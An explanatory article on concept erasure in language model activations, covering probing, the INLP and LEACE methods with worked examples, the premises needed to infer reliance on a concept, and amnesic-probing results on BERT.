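# Does erasing a concept from a model's activations prove that the model relied on it?

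## What an erasure experiment does and what "relying on a concept" means

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing the internal state of a neural network. Researchers pick a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the gender of the person a text describes, and alter the numbers the network has computed so that a simple classifier can no longer predict the property from them. Some do this to change the network, such as to keep gender out of a hiring decision or to remove dangerous knowledge from a chatbot. Others do it to learn how the network works. They infer that the network relied on the concept if its behaviour changes after the erasure, and that it did not if its behaviour stays the same. Whether either inference is sound depends on what "relying" means and on conditions that researchers rarely check in a single experiment.

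### Activations, probes and projection

A language model converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them in a series of stages called layers. An activation is the vector at one layer for one position in the text. BERT, the model used in much of the early work on erasure, takes a sentence in which some words may be hidden, runs it through 12 layers with 768 numbers per activation, and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. BERT is a transformer, so each layer adds its result to the activation it received. The activation at a given layer is therefore the word's initial encoding plus everything that earlier layers have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally.

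In this research, a concept, written Z, is a property of the input with labelled values. Part of speech is convenient to test because linguists have labelled it in large bodies of text and it helps in guessing a missing word. For example, a verb is much more likely than an article after "she wanted to".

An activation h of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is another list of 768 numbers, w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, h·w, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Many concepts line up with directions. For example, activations for verbs tend to fall on one side and activations for nouns on the other. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list exceptions.

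A linear probe uses the alignment. Researchers collect activations for words whose part of speech they know, then train a small classifier to find weights w and an offset b such that the score h·w + b separates one part of speech from another. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a probe on BERT's activations. It identified the part of speech correctly for 92% of words, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one.

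The same weights show where to cut. Projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along w and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of w's entries. For example, in two dimensions instead of 768, let h = (5, 1) and w = (1, 1). Then h·w = 6 and ‖w‖² = 2, so the formula subtracts 3 × (1, 1) and gives h′ = (2, −2). The new point has no component along w, since h′·w = 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0. The edit does the same to every activation, so the probe returns the same score for every word. A concept with a dozen values needs about a dozen directions, and the edit removes all of them together.

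### Why a successful probe does not show use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, explains why the probe's 92% accuracy doesn't show that BERT uses parts of speech. Researchers first train the model on its own task, then train the probe on activations copied from the model. Training the probe doesn't involve the model's predictions. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that parts of speech can be predicted from the activations, but the model's later layers may not use that information.

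In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The concept of tense could not help with the task because it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense, using other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. When the same type of network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe was 82.9% accurate. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to a little over 60%, still above chance.

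A probe's success may also come partly from what the probe itself learns, rather than from information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) describes tests that give every word type a random label, so that a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label.

Later work has found that how well a probe can read a concept from activations doesn't always match how much those activations affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the last layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but altering those activations did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations for the same parts did affect the answer, although the probe could read the count from them only weakly.

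Finding information in a model's activations also doesn't show which way that information pushes the output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports on a small language model at a point in training when it did worse than chance on a two-choice test. A probe found a direction that distinguished prompts with a repeated word from prompts without one. Removing this direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, even though the direction had seemed a likely cause of the wrong answers. Subtracting it at two and four times its strength lowered accuracy further. The first drop amounts to about eight of the 300 prompts, so the steady decline is better evidence than any one figure.

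The remedy is to intervene on the model's activations, an idea Belinkov traces to a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues. They used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues went further and removed the concept. They reasoned that if a model uses a concept for a task, removing it should make the model worse at the task, and that if removing it has little or no effect, the concept contributes little. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still presents removal as the step from decoding a feature to estimating its effect on behaviour.

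### The steps of an erasure experiment

The version in *LEACE* (2023), which repeats the part-of-speech test on BERT, is typical.

1. Label the data. The researchers took English sentences in which linguists had tagged every word with one of 18 coarse parts of speech. BERT splits some words into pieces, and each piece inherited the tag of its word.
2. Fit the eraser. They ran the sentences through BERT, stored the activations at one layer, and computed from activations and tags which directions to remove. Two methods dominate. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) calculates the smallest edit after which no linear probe beats a constant guess.
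3. Edit in mid-computation. They ran BERT up to the chosen layer, paused, and replaced each activation with its edited version.
4. Finish the run. The remaining layers processed the edited activations with their original weights and produced a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
5. Compare. They set the accuracy and the loss (a measure of how improbable the model found the right words) against those of an unedited run, and against a run in which they had removed a random set of directions of the same size.

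An erasure experiment never retrains the model, so the result is a finding about the original model. Elazar and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using an older technique that removes information by further training.

Elazar and colleagues measured both how often BERT's top prediction was right and how much its full set of probabilities changed, because an edit can change the probabilities a good deal without changing the top prediction. The third step can go wrong because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*, software for some kinds of model returns a different vector from the one that the next layer receives. A researcher can then make the mistake of fitting the eraser on the first vector and editing the second, without seeing an error message. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the difference was 31% of the vector's size midway through the layers and over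 90% at either end.

### Three senses of reliance

*LEACE* concedes that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is "often vague and application-specific", and works from the minimum condition that the model's outputs must share information with the concept. Meeting this condition shows little about how the model works. A model that predicts words well will meet it for part of speech, whatever its inner workings, because words have parts of speech. "Use" also has at least three stronger meanings, and a toy model is enough to show how they differ.

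Suppose a model must complete "She wanted to ___" with either "leave" or "departure". Its activation at the gap contains a number z, equal to +1 if a verb belongs there and −1 if a noun does. A later layer computes a second number, u, directly from the preceding word, equal to +1 after "to" and −1 after "the". The model computes z + 0.5u and picks the verb if the total is positive.

In an ordinary run, the total is 1.5 and the model answers "leave". Changing z to −1 makes the total −0.5 and the answer "departure", so the output varies with the concept as the activation represents it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliance" in this sense, to mean that the answer would change if the concept changed. Here, too, "reliance" has this meaning unless qualified.

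If we delete z by setting it to zero, the total is 0.5 and the model still answers "leave". So the output varies with the concept, but the model does not need the concept in that activation, because the preceding word is enough. If the model used only z and not the preceding word, deleting z would make the total zero, and the model would have no basis for choosing an answer. The concept would then be needed, in the sense that removing it breaks the behaviour.

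The last sense concerns what actually caused the output in a given run. Suppose we rebuild the model so that z alone normally determines the answer, and add a backup component that supplies a verb after the word "to" only when the first mechanism doesn't yield one. If we delete z or set it to −1, the backup produces "leave". Neither experiment changes the output, even though the concept caused it in the ordinary run, when the backup was idle.

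Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to the theory of causation that interpretability experiments assume. Under this theory, which goes back to David Hume and which David Lewis made precise in 1973, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis observed that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so experiments built on the theory tend to miss causes that have a substitute.

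The difference between the first two senses also appears in real models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the effects of inserting and removing features for relations between words in Llama 3.1, an open language model. For hypernymy, the relation of "animal" to "dog", inserting the features strongly shifted predictions towards that relation, while removing them did little. For hyponymy, the same relation in the other direction, both interventions had clear effects. The paper explains this by saying that many features carry hypernymy redundantly, while hyponymy depends on a compact set. The predictions came from a probe reading the model, not from the model's own text, so the result concerns how the model stores these relations more than how it answers questions about them.

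The first two senses coincide in simpler models. Fel and colleagues prove that when the final score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, deleting the concept and exchanging it for another example's value both have no effect exactly when the score gives no weight to the concept's direction. In the toy model, deletion lowered the total from 1.5 to 0.5, but a researcher who recorded only the chosen word would have missed the change.

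### Reliance and expression

Reliance also differs from expression, which is how much of a concept appears in a model's output or activations. Fel and colleagues use the example of refusal. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful, so it relies on the concept of harmfulness even though the text it writes contains nothing harmful.

The opposite can also happen. A model that screens résumés may mention an applicant's gender in its summary and still give the same score it would give anyone else with that record. An outside reader can see whether the summary mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it, because that is determined by how the model computes the score.

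If a model's refusals depend on recognising harmfulness, successfully erasing harmfulness from its activations would disable those refusals, and the model would produce more harmful text. Someone who wants the résumé score to ignore gender does not need to erase gender from the activations. Fel and colleagues allow the concept to stay there as long as it does not affect the score.

### Two inferences and their premises

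Elazar and colleagues begin from a conditional: if the model uses the concept, removing it will do harm. Taken by itself, the conditional supports only the negative conclusion. No harm, therefore no use. The positive conclusion runs the other way, from harm to use, and a great many things besides the loss of a concept can harm a network. Each inference needs premises of its own. To get from a change in behaviour to reliance, a researcher has to assume that:

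1. the erased concept is gone from the activations;
2. the edit altered nothing else that the behaviour needs;
3. later layers process the edited activations as they process ordinary ones;
4. behaviour changed by more than a control edit changes it.

To get from no change to no reliance, the researcher again needs premise 1, and has to add that:

5. no other route supplies the concept.

An edit meant to erase a concept can leave it in the activations. Jiang shows how easily this happens with the common shortcut of deleting only the one direction that a probe has found. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe is now useless, but a new probe trained on the edited activations easily finds y in the second copy. If later layers read the first copy, the model fails at its task and seems to need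 the concept, even though the concept is still there. If they read the second copy, the model's behavior doesn't change and the concept seems irrelevant.

Both patterns appeared in Jiang's experiments on small models that track simple properties of a sequence. In a transformer that counts how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of task accuracy, yet a newly trained probe still read the depth perfectly. Jiang concludes that such a test measures whether a model is fragile to the loss of one coordinate. When he instead kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, he found that most of the task performance depended on representations that had looked inert. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 3%. Training a fresh probe after the edit takes little compute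 and catches the worst failures. It can't establish that the concept is completely gone, because a linear probe detects only linearly readable information, and the network's later layers are nonlinear and may use information the probe misses.

The second premise is that the edit was selective, meaning that it altered nothing else of importance. This can fail because concepts are often correlated. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's grammatical role, which correlates with its position in the sentence. An edit that removes the role may also remove some information about position, which would harm a model that needed only the position. To test for selectivity, they erased part of speech, then attached a code for the word's true part of speech to each activation and retrained the later layers. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. They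 acknowledge, however, that the edit may also have removed other information, and that the retrained layers may have learned to compensate for its loss.

Even a complete and selective edit can produce an activation unlike any that the network computes on ordinary inputs. In the toy model, z was always +1 or −1, and deletion made it 0. If a later layer multiplies its output by z², the multiplier is always 1 on ordinary inputs, so the layer treats nouns and verbs identically and swapping one for the other changes nothing. Deletion makes the multiplier 0, which wipes out the layer's output. The model's behaviour then collapses, even though the output never varied with part of speech. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that researchers often don't test the assumption that edited activations resemble natural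 ones. They examined three common ways of intervening on activations, none of them a deletion of the kind described here, and found that all three moved activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers are insensitive to them, but others can activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

Premise 4 includes a control because nearly any edit does some damage. Researchers usually remove an equal number of random directions and count only the eraser's effect beyond that baseline. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a direction that a probe uses to tell true statements from false ones flipped a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 features identified as important to that direction flipped 12.1%, while removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%. The fair comparison is between 12.1% and 0.7%, because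 both edits remove 16 features.

Even then, a random direction may be too weak a comparison, because activations may barely vary along it, leaving little to remove. Jiang therefore added random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's, and removing these also had very little effect. A random control corrects for the size of an edit, but it cannot substitute for the second premise, because a random direction is unlikely to contain the position information that is correlated with part of speech.

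Premise 5 belongs to the negative inference. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that a model doesn't use the information, since redundant copies or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour. For example, erasing part of speech at one position leaves the neighbouring words intact, so a later layer could infer from a preceding "to" that a verb should follow. Hypernymy in Llama 3.1 is a documented example of such redundancy.

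If premises 2 to 4 of the positive inference hold, a change in the output after erasure shows that the output varies with part of speech, because the edited activation differs from the original only in part of speech and later layers treat it like any other activation. Even an incomplete erasure could show this. If premise 1 also holds, the experiment shows that the model can't keep up the behaviour without the concept itself, not merely without one copy of it. By Lewis's standard, the concept was then also a cause of the output in each run where removing it changed the output. These conclusions apply to the layer, task and texts in the experiment, and may not hold for others.

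The negative inference establishes less. If the concept is gone, no other route supplies it, and behaviour is unchanged, then the model does not need the concept. If the test sentences also vary the concept independently of everything else in the activation, then the output does not vary with it either. But neither result shows whether the concept was the actual cause of the output in the ordinary run. A model might ordinarily use part of speech to arrive at "leave", but copy "leave" from an earlier sentence when part of speech is erased. Copying does not supply the concept, so premise 5 is satisfied and the output is unchanged, but it would be false to infer that part of speech had played no role in the ordinary run. To exclude that case, a researcher would have to rule out every other route to the same output, including those that have nothing to do with part of speech.

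## How INLP and LEACE remove a concept

Both inferences from an erasure experiment assume that the concept is gone from the edited activations. INLP finds the directions to delete by training one probe after another, while LEACE calculates them from averages and covariances. Researchers still use both methods as baselines for new erasers, as Pont and Garth (2026) do in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*.

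### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP to keep attributes such as gender out of decisions based on text. The nullspace of a probe is the set of activations for which its weighted sum h·w is zero, so projecting onto it means removing each activation's component along w. INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
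2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations. If it beats always guessing the most common label, return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and combine the projections into one matrix P. The edit is then h′ = Ph for any activation, with or without a label.

One round is rarely enough, because many directions contain some information about a concept. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, the first direction separated "he" and "his" from "she" and "her". The third had names such as "Mark" and "Darren" at one end and "actress" and "Zumba" at the other. The fifth had "1935" and "1955" at one end and "yoga" at the other, and it is hard to say what deleting that direction removes besides gender.

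Each new probe's weights are perpendicular to those of all earlier probes. This is because training starts with the weights at zero and adds multiples of the activations, which no longer have any component along the deleted directions. The order of the projections therefore doesn't matter, and P deletes all the directions at once. Each round removes one dimension if the concept has two values, and several if it has more.

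Researchers have to decide when to stop INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, at 35 for word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of short biographies. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the latest probe's accuracy on held-out data was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. INLP can remove a large part of the activation before reaching that point. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP for part of speech removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a linear probe still did better than always guessing the most common label.

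A small example shows how INLP can both leave the concept in and remove too much. Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ and x₂. The second entry, x₂, is a feature unrelated to the concept Z. Both x₂ and Z are +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the first entry is their sum, x₁ = x₂ + Z. The four equally likely activations (x₁, x₂) are (2, 1) and (0, −1) when Z is +1, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) when Z is −1.

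The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, which equals Z, so its weights are w = (1, −1). Projection subtracts (Z/2)(1, −1) from each activation and leaves x₂ + Z/2 in both entries. The first probe now always returns zero, but the activations still contain information about Z. Both entries equal 1.5 or −0.5 when Z is +1, and 0.5 or −1.5 when Z is −1. Guessing +1 when the value exceeds 1, and −1 otherwise, is right 75% of the time.

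Whether INLP continues depends on its stopping rule. The four values are symmetric around zero, so a probe trained in the usual way puts its threshold at zero and is right only half the time. If the rule uses the probe's accuracy, INLP stops with Z still in the activations. If it uses the probe's loss, INLP continues, because the loss is lower than that of a constant guess. All the remaining variation lies along the direction (1, 1), so the second round deletes that direction and turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes both Z and x₂.

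INLP therefore can't satisfy both premises here, because one round leaves some of the concept in place and a second alters something else important.

### When no linear probe can find the concept

A better method requires knowing exactly what has to change in the activations for linear probes to fail. Ravfogel and colleagues called activations linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict the concept more accurately than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* defines linear guardedness by loss instead. The activations linearly guard Z if, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the activation and always gives the same scores. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl or is straight, and the losses commonly used to train linear probes are convex.

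With this definition, *LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent, so that if one holds, they all do:

- The activations linearly guard Z.
- The average activation is the same for every value of Z.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every label. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.)
- Every linear function of the activation has the same average for every value of Z.

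The proof that equal averages imply guardedness takes three lines. It uses Jensen's inequality, which states that for a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average input. For example, the squares of 1 and 3 average 5, while the square of their average is 4. Let the probe's prediction be Ah + b, where A is a matrix of weights, let L be the loss, and let μ be the average of all activations. Then:

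average loss = Σ P(Z = z) · E[ L(Ah + b, z) | Z = z ]

≥ Σ P(Z = z) · L( A·E[h | Z = z] + b, z )

= Σ P(Z = z) · L( Aμ + b, z )

The first line splits the average loss by the value of the concept. The second applies Jensen's inequality within each group, where the probe's average output equals its output at the average activation because the probe is linear. The third replaces each group's average activation with μ, which it equals by assumption. The prediction Aμ + b does not depend on the activation, so the last line is the loss of a constant predictor. Every linear probe therefore does at least as badly as some constant predictor.

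The reverse direction can be shown informally. Suppose the average activations for verbs and nouns differ. Adding a very small weight along that difference to a probe that makes the best constant guess raises its score for "verb" on average for verbs and lowers it for nouns. This reduces cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, so a linear probe can do better than the best constant guess.

The link to covariance is a matter of arithmetic. Let Zⱼ be 1 for words with label j and 0 for all others. Then:

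Cov(hᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · ( E[hᵢ | Z = j] − E[hᵢ] )

The covariance is zero exactly when words with label j have the same average value of entry i as words in general.

The theorem makes erasure much simpler, because making the group averages equal stops all linear probes from detecting the concept at once, instead of one probe at a time. With 18 parts of speech, the averages can differ along at most 17 directions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT in the experiment where INLP removed 360.

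It also explains what went wrong with INLP in the example. The average activation is (1, 0) when Z is +1 and (−1, 0) when Z is −1, so the averages differ only in the first entry. But INLP's first probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the unrelated feature and makes the prediction more accurate. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear regression, the best probe's direction generally differs from the direction of covariance with the concept, which is the one that must be removed. INLP may therefore delete more dimensions than necessary.

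However, equal averages do not guarantee that accuracy falls to chance. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that a few outliers can pull a group's average away from most of its members. Suppose four verbs have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four nouns have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant guess. Yet labelling positive values as verbs and negative values as nouns classifies six of the eight words correctly.

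### The LEACE formula

LEACE makes an affine edit to each activation h, multiplying it by a matrix P and adding a fixed vector b to get h′ = Ph + b. Adding a fixed vector doesn't alter covariance, so only P matters for removing the concept. Let Σ be the matrix of covariances between the entries of the activation and the labels. The edit changes this matrix to PΣ, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ = 0.

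Many edits satisfy this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between h and h′:

h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

The matrices on the right correspond to three steps:

1. Whitening. Subtract the average activation μ and multiply by W, which rescales and mixes the entries so that every direction has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated.
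2. Projection. Use Q to pick out the part of the whitened activation that lies along directions of covariance with the labels.
3. Unwhitening. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

In the four-point example, the average activation is zero, and whitening turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ − x₂, 3x₂ − x₁)/√5. Substituting x₁ = x₂ + Z gives (x₂ + 2Z, 2x₂ − Z)/√5. The concept now contributes along (2, −1) and the unrelated feature along (1, 2). These directions are perpendicular, since 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, whereas before whitening they were (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are at 45 degrees to each other. The projection can therefore pick out the concept's part without including any of the feature's. Unwhitening turns the concept's part into (Z, 0), and subtracting this from (x₂ + Z, x₂) leaves (x₂, x₂).

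The concept is gone and the other feature is intact. The table shows the result for all four activations, along with INLP and an orthogonal projection that sets the first entry to zero.

| Z | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
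| +1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The orthogonal projection to (0, x₂) also removes Z completely and keeps x₂ in the second entry, but it changes the activations more than LEACE does. Its squared change is x₁², which is 4, 0, 0 and 4 for the four activations, or 2 on average. LEACE changes the first entry by Z each time, so its mean squared change is 1.

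The condition PΣ = 0 fixes the direction that the edit must remove, but not the space where the edited points land. Earlier researchers had assumed that the best eraser would be an orthogonal projection, because it moves a point to the nearest place in a given space, but a different space can be closer to the points on average. In the example, both edits move points horizontally. The orthogonal projection moves them to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves them to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, which is closer on average. Mathematicians call a projection like LEACE's oblique because it moves points at a slant to the space where they land.

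LEACE replaces each entry of the activation with the best linear estimate of it from the parts that do not covary with the concept. Here x₂ is the best such estimate of x₁, so LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂ when it erases Z. Estimating each entry is a separate least-squares problem, so the same edit remains the best even if the measure of change weights some entries more than others.

This can affect what an experiment seems to show. Suppose a later layer uses only the first entry, as a rough copy of x₂. Under the orthogonal projection, the layer receives 0 and fails even though it did not use Z, whereas under LEACE it receives x₂ and keeps working. LEACE therefore reduces one source of false positives, but a small change in distance does not prove that later layers process the edited activation as they would an ordinary one.

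When a concept has only two values, the formula takes a form that makes it easy to compare with other methods. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, and let v be the weights of the best least-squares probe. If the activations vary in every direction, then:

h′ = h − ( v·(h − μ) / v·d ) d

LEACE uses the probe to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the difference in averages. A round of INLP both measures and subtracts along v, so the averages can still differ afterward.

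An even smaller edit, which *LEACE* calls Oracle LEACE, is possible if every activation's label is known during editing. It shifts each group of activations that share a label so that the group's average equals the overall average, without changing the differences within the group. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so researchers can apply it to new, unlabeled text.

### Mean projection, SAL and R-LACE

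Three other erasers also delete directions by projection, but their projections are orthogonal. Mean projection, introduced by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, deletes the direction of d, the difference between the two group averages. It takes one projection, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15 in their tests on gender. In the four-point example, mean projection gives (0, x₂).

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which extends the idea to concepts with several values. SAL ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the labels and deletes the highest-ranked ones. If it deletes every direction with any covariance, the LEACE theorem guarantees that it works, but it generally changes the activations more than LEACE does.

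R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats erasure as a game in which one player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss and the other chooses a projection of fixed size to maximise it. For classification, the solution has no exact formula, so R-LACE uses gradient descent to search a smoother set of matrices that contains the projections.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) studies activation steering, in which researchers control a model by adding or removing a direction in its activations. The standard way to remove a behaviour is mean projection, which projects out the normalised difference in averages. The paper proves that this is the same as LEACE when the activations are already centred and whitened. When the entries are correlated, as in the four-point example, the two edits differ.

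### Concept scrubbing

After an edit at a single layer, later layers may recover the concept from neighbouring words. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer:

1. Convert the texts into initial activations.
2. Fit LEACE to the activations at the current layer, using the labels.
3. Edit those activations straight away.
4. Run the layer on the edited activations to produce the next layer's activations.
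5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

To erase a concept at several layers, erasers are fitted in sequence, each to activations that already reflect all the earlier edits. It would be simpler to run the unedited model once, fit an eraser for each layer, and apply them all together, but an eraser works only if it deletes the directions in which the concept covaries with the activations it actually receives. Earlier edits can change those directions. For example, the second layer's activations in the unedited model might carry part of speech along direction a. After erasure at the first layer, the network might instead compute part of speech from neighbouring words and store it along direction b. An eraser fitted to the unedited model would delete a and leave b.

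Scrubbing depends on each edit being small. According to *LEACE*, INLP damages other information so much that applying it at several layers makes a language model produce gibberish. In early tests, LEACE made the activations at certain layers of some models grow until the calculation broke down. This could happen because LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen a vector, unlike an orthogonal one. The solution was to check whether LEACE would increase the total variance and, if so, to mix its matrix with that of an orthogonal projection until the total matched the original. Both matrices satisfy PΣ = 0, so any mixture of them does too, and the concept stays erased.

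The procedure is also practical for fairly large models. The researchers scrubbed language models with up to 30 billion parameters, fitting the erasers on about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Storing every activation between layers took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them when needed saves that space, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

Other researchers have used scrubbing to test for more specific knowledge. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes using it to remove syntactic features, such as which words form a phrase, from models trained to translate and to convert sentences into logical form.

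### What the guarantee covers

The LEACE theorem is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers, the data used for fitting, the concept as labelled, and the activations at the point where the edit is made.

A network's later layers can use information nonlinearly. In the example with the outliers, the averages are equal but the values are distributed differently, so even a simple threshold could use what remains of the concept. How much a nonlinear probe recovers in practice has to be measured.

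The group averages are exactly equal in the sample used to fit the eraser. In new text from the same source they are only approximately equal, and in other kinds of text they may differ considerably. Ravfogel and colleagues warn of this for INLP, and add that a concept can be undetectable in a dataset as a whole but detectable in part of it. Suppose that along some direction, female nurses are at +1 and male nurses at −1, while female surgeons are at −1 and male surgeons at +1, with equal numbers in each group. The averages for women and men are both zero, so an eraser fitted to the whole dataset does not remove this direction, even though it perfectly separates women from men among nurses. To reduce the problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

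The labels define the concept. If they distinguish nouns from verbs but not past-tense verbs from present-tense ones, the eraser equalises the averages for nouns and verbs and may leave tense readable. Labels can also be wrong. Concept scrubbing used part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger, so the guarantee applied to the tagger's output. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the edit removes only the labelled concept. The edit can remove other information that shares the concept's directions, and later methods such as SPLINCE are designed to preserve chosen information.

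The last limit is that the eraser is fitted only to labels for each word's own part of speech, so the activation for a neighbouring word may still reveal the part of speech of "leave". Scrubbing extends the edit to every layer but has the same limit because it uses the same labels.

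## What erasure experiments on language models found

Many erasure experiments on language models follow the design of Elazar and colleagues, who called it amnesic probing. In their main test, they gave BERT complete sentences, took the activations from the last of its 12 layers, erased a linguistic property with INLP, and had the output layer predict the word at each position. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so the task was close to copying, and the unedited model got 94% of words right.

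### Amnesic probing on BERT

The researchers tested six properties. Coarse part of speech has 12 values, such as noun and verb. Fine part of speech has 45, which also separate, for example, singular nouns from plural ones. The 41 dependency labels give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The other three properties were the type of named entity (such as person or place), whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one.

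Each test had two controls. One deleted an equal number of random directions, and the other restored the correct label before retraining the output layer. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after erasure | After random deletion | After giving the label back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
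| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The evidence that the model relied on a concept is strongest for coarse part of speech. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by 4. Giving the label back and retraining raised accuracy to 97.3%. The same steps added 3 to 4 points when the researchers left the activations unedited, so the right baseline is 97% to 98% rather than the original 94%. By that comparison, restoring the label recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Named-entity type shows the same pattern with a smaller effect.

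Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information with INLP did far more damage than random deletion. Restoring the labels still left accuracy about 5 points below that of an undamaged model given labels, so some of the loss must have come from other information that INLP removed.

The result for dependency labels is very weak evidence that the model relied on them. INLP deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. But deleting random directions cut it to 12.3%, and a five-point difference is hard to interpret when both edits destroy most of the model's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues still list dependency labels among the information that matters for word prediction, although they accept that the edit also removed unrelated features.

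The dependency label alone can't explain the 73.8% in the last column, because thousands of words can be the subject of a sentence. The retrained output layer must have recovered much of each word's identity from what remained of the activation. Part of the fall to 7.1% therefore occurred because the original output layer couldn't use information that was still there. Retraining the output layer without the label would show how large that part was, but the controls don't include such a run.

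Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy on the copying task, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use them at this point in the network. However, deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most a quarter of a point, so this task is not very sensitive to small edits. The researchers also ran a harder version, in which they hid each word and BERT had to infer it from the rest of the sentence. The unedited model got 57.7% of words right. Erasing phrase ends lowered this by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT does use phrase ends when it has to infer a hidden word.

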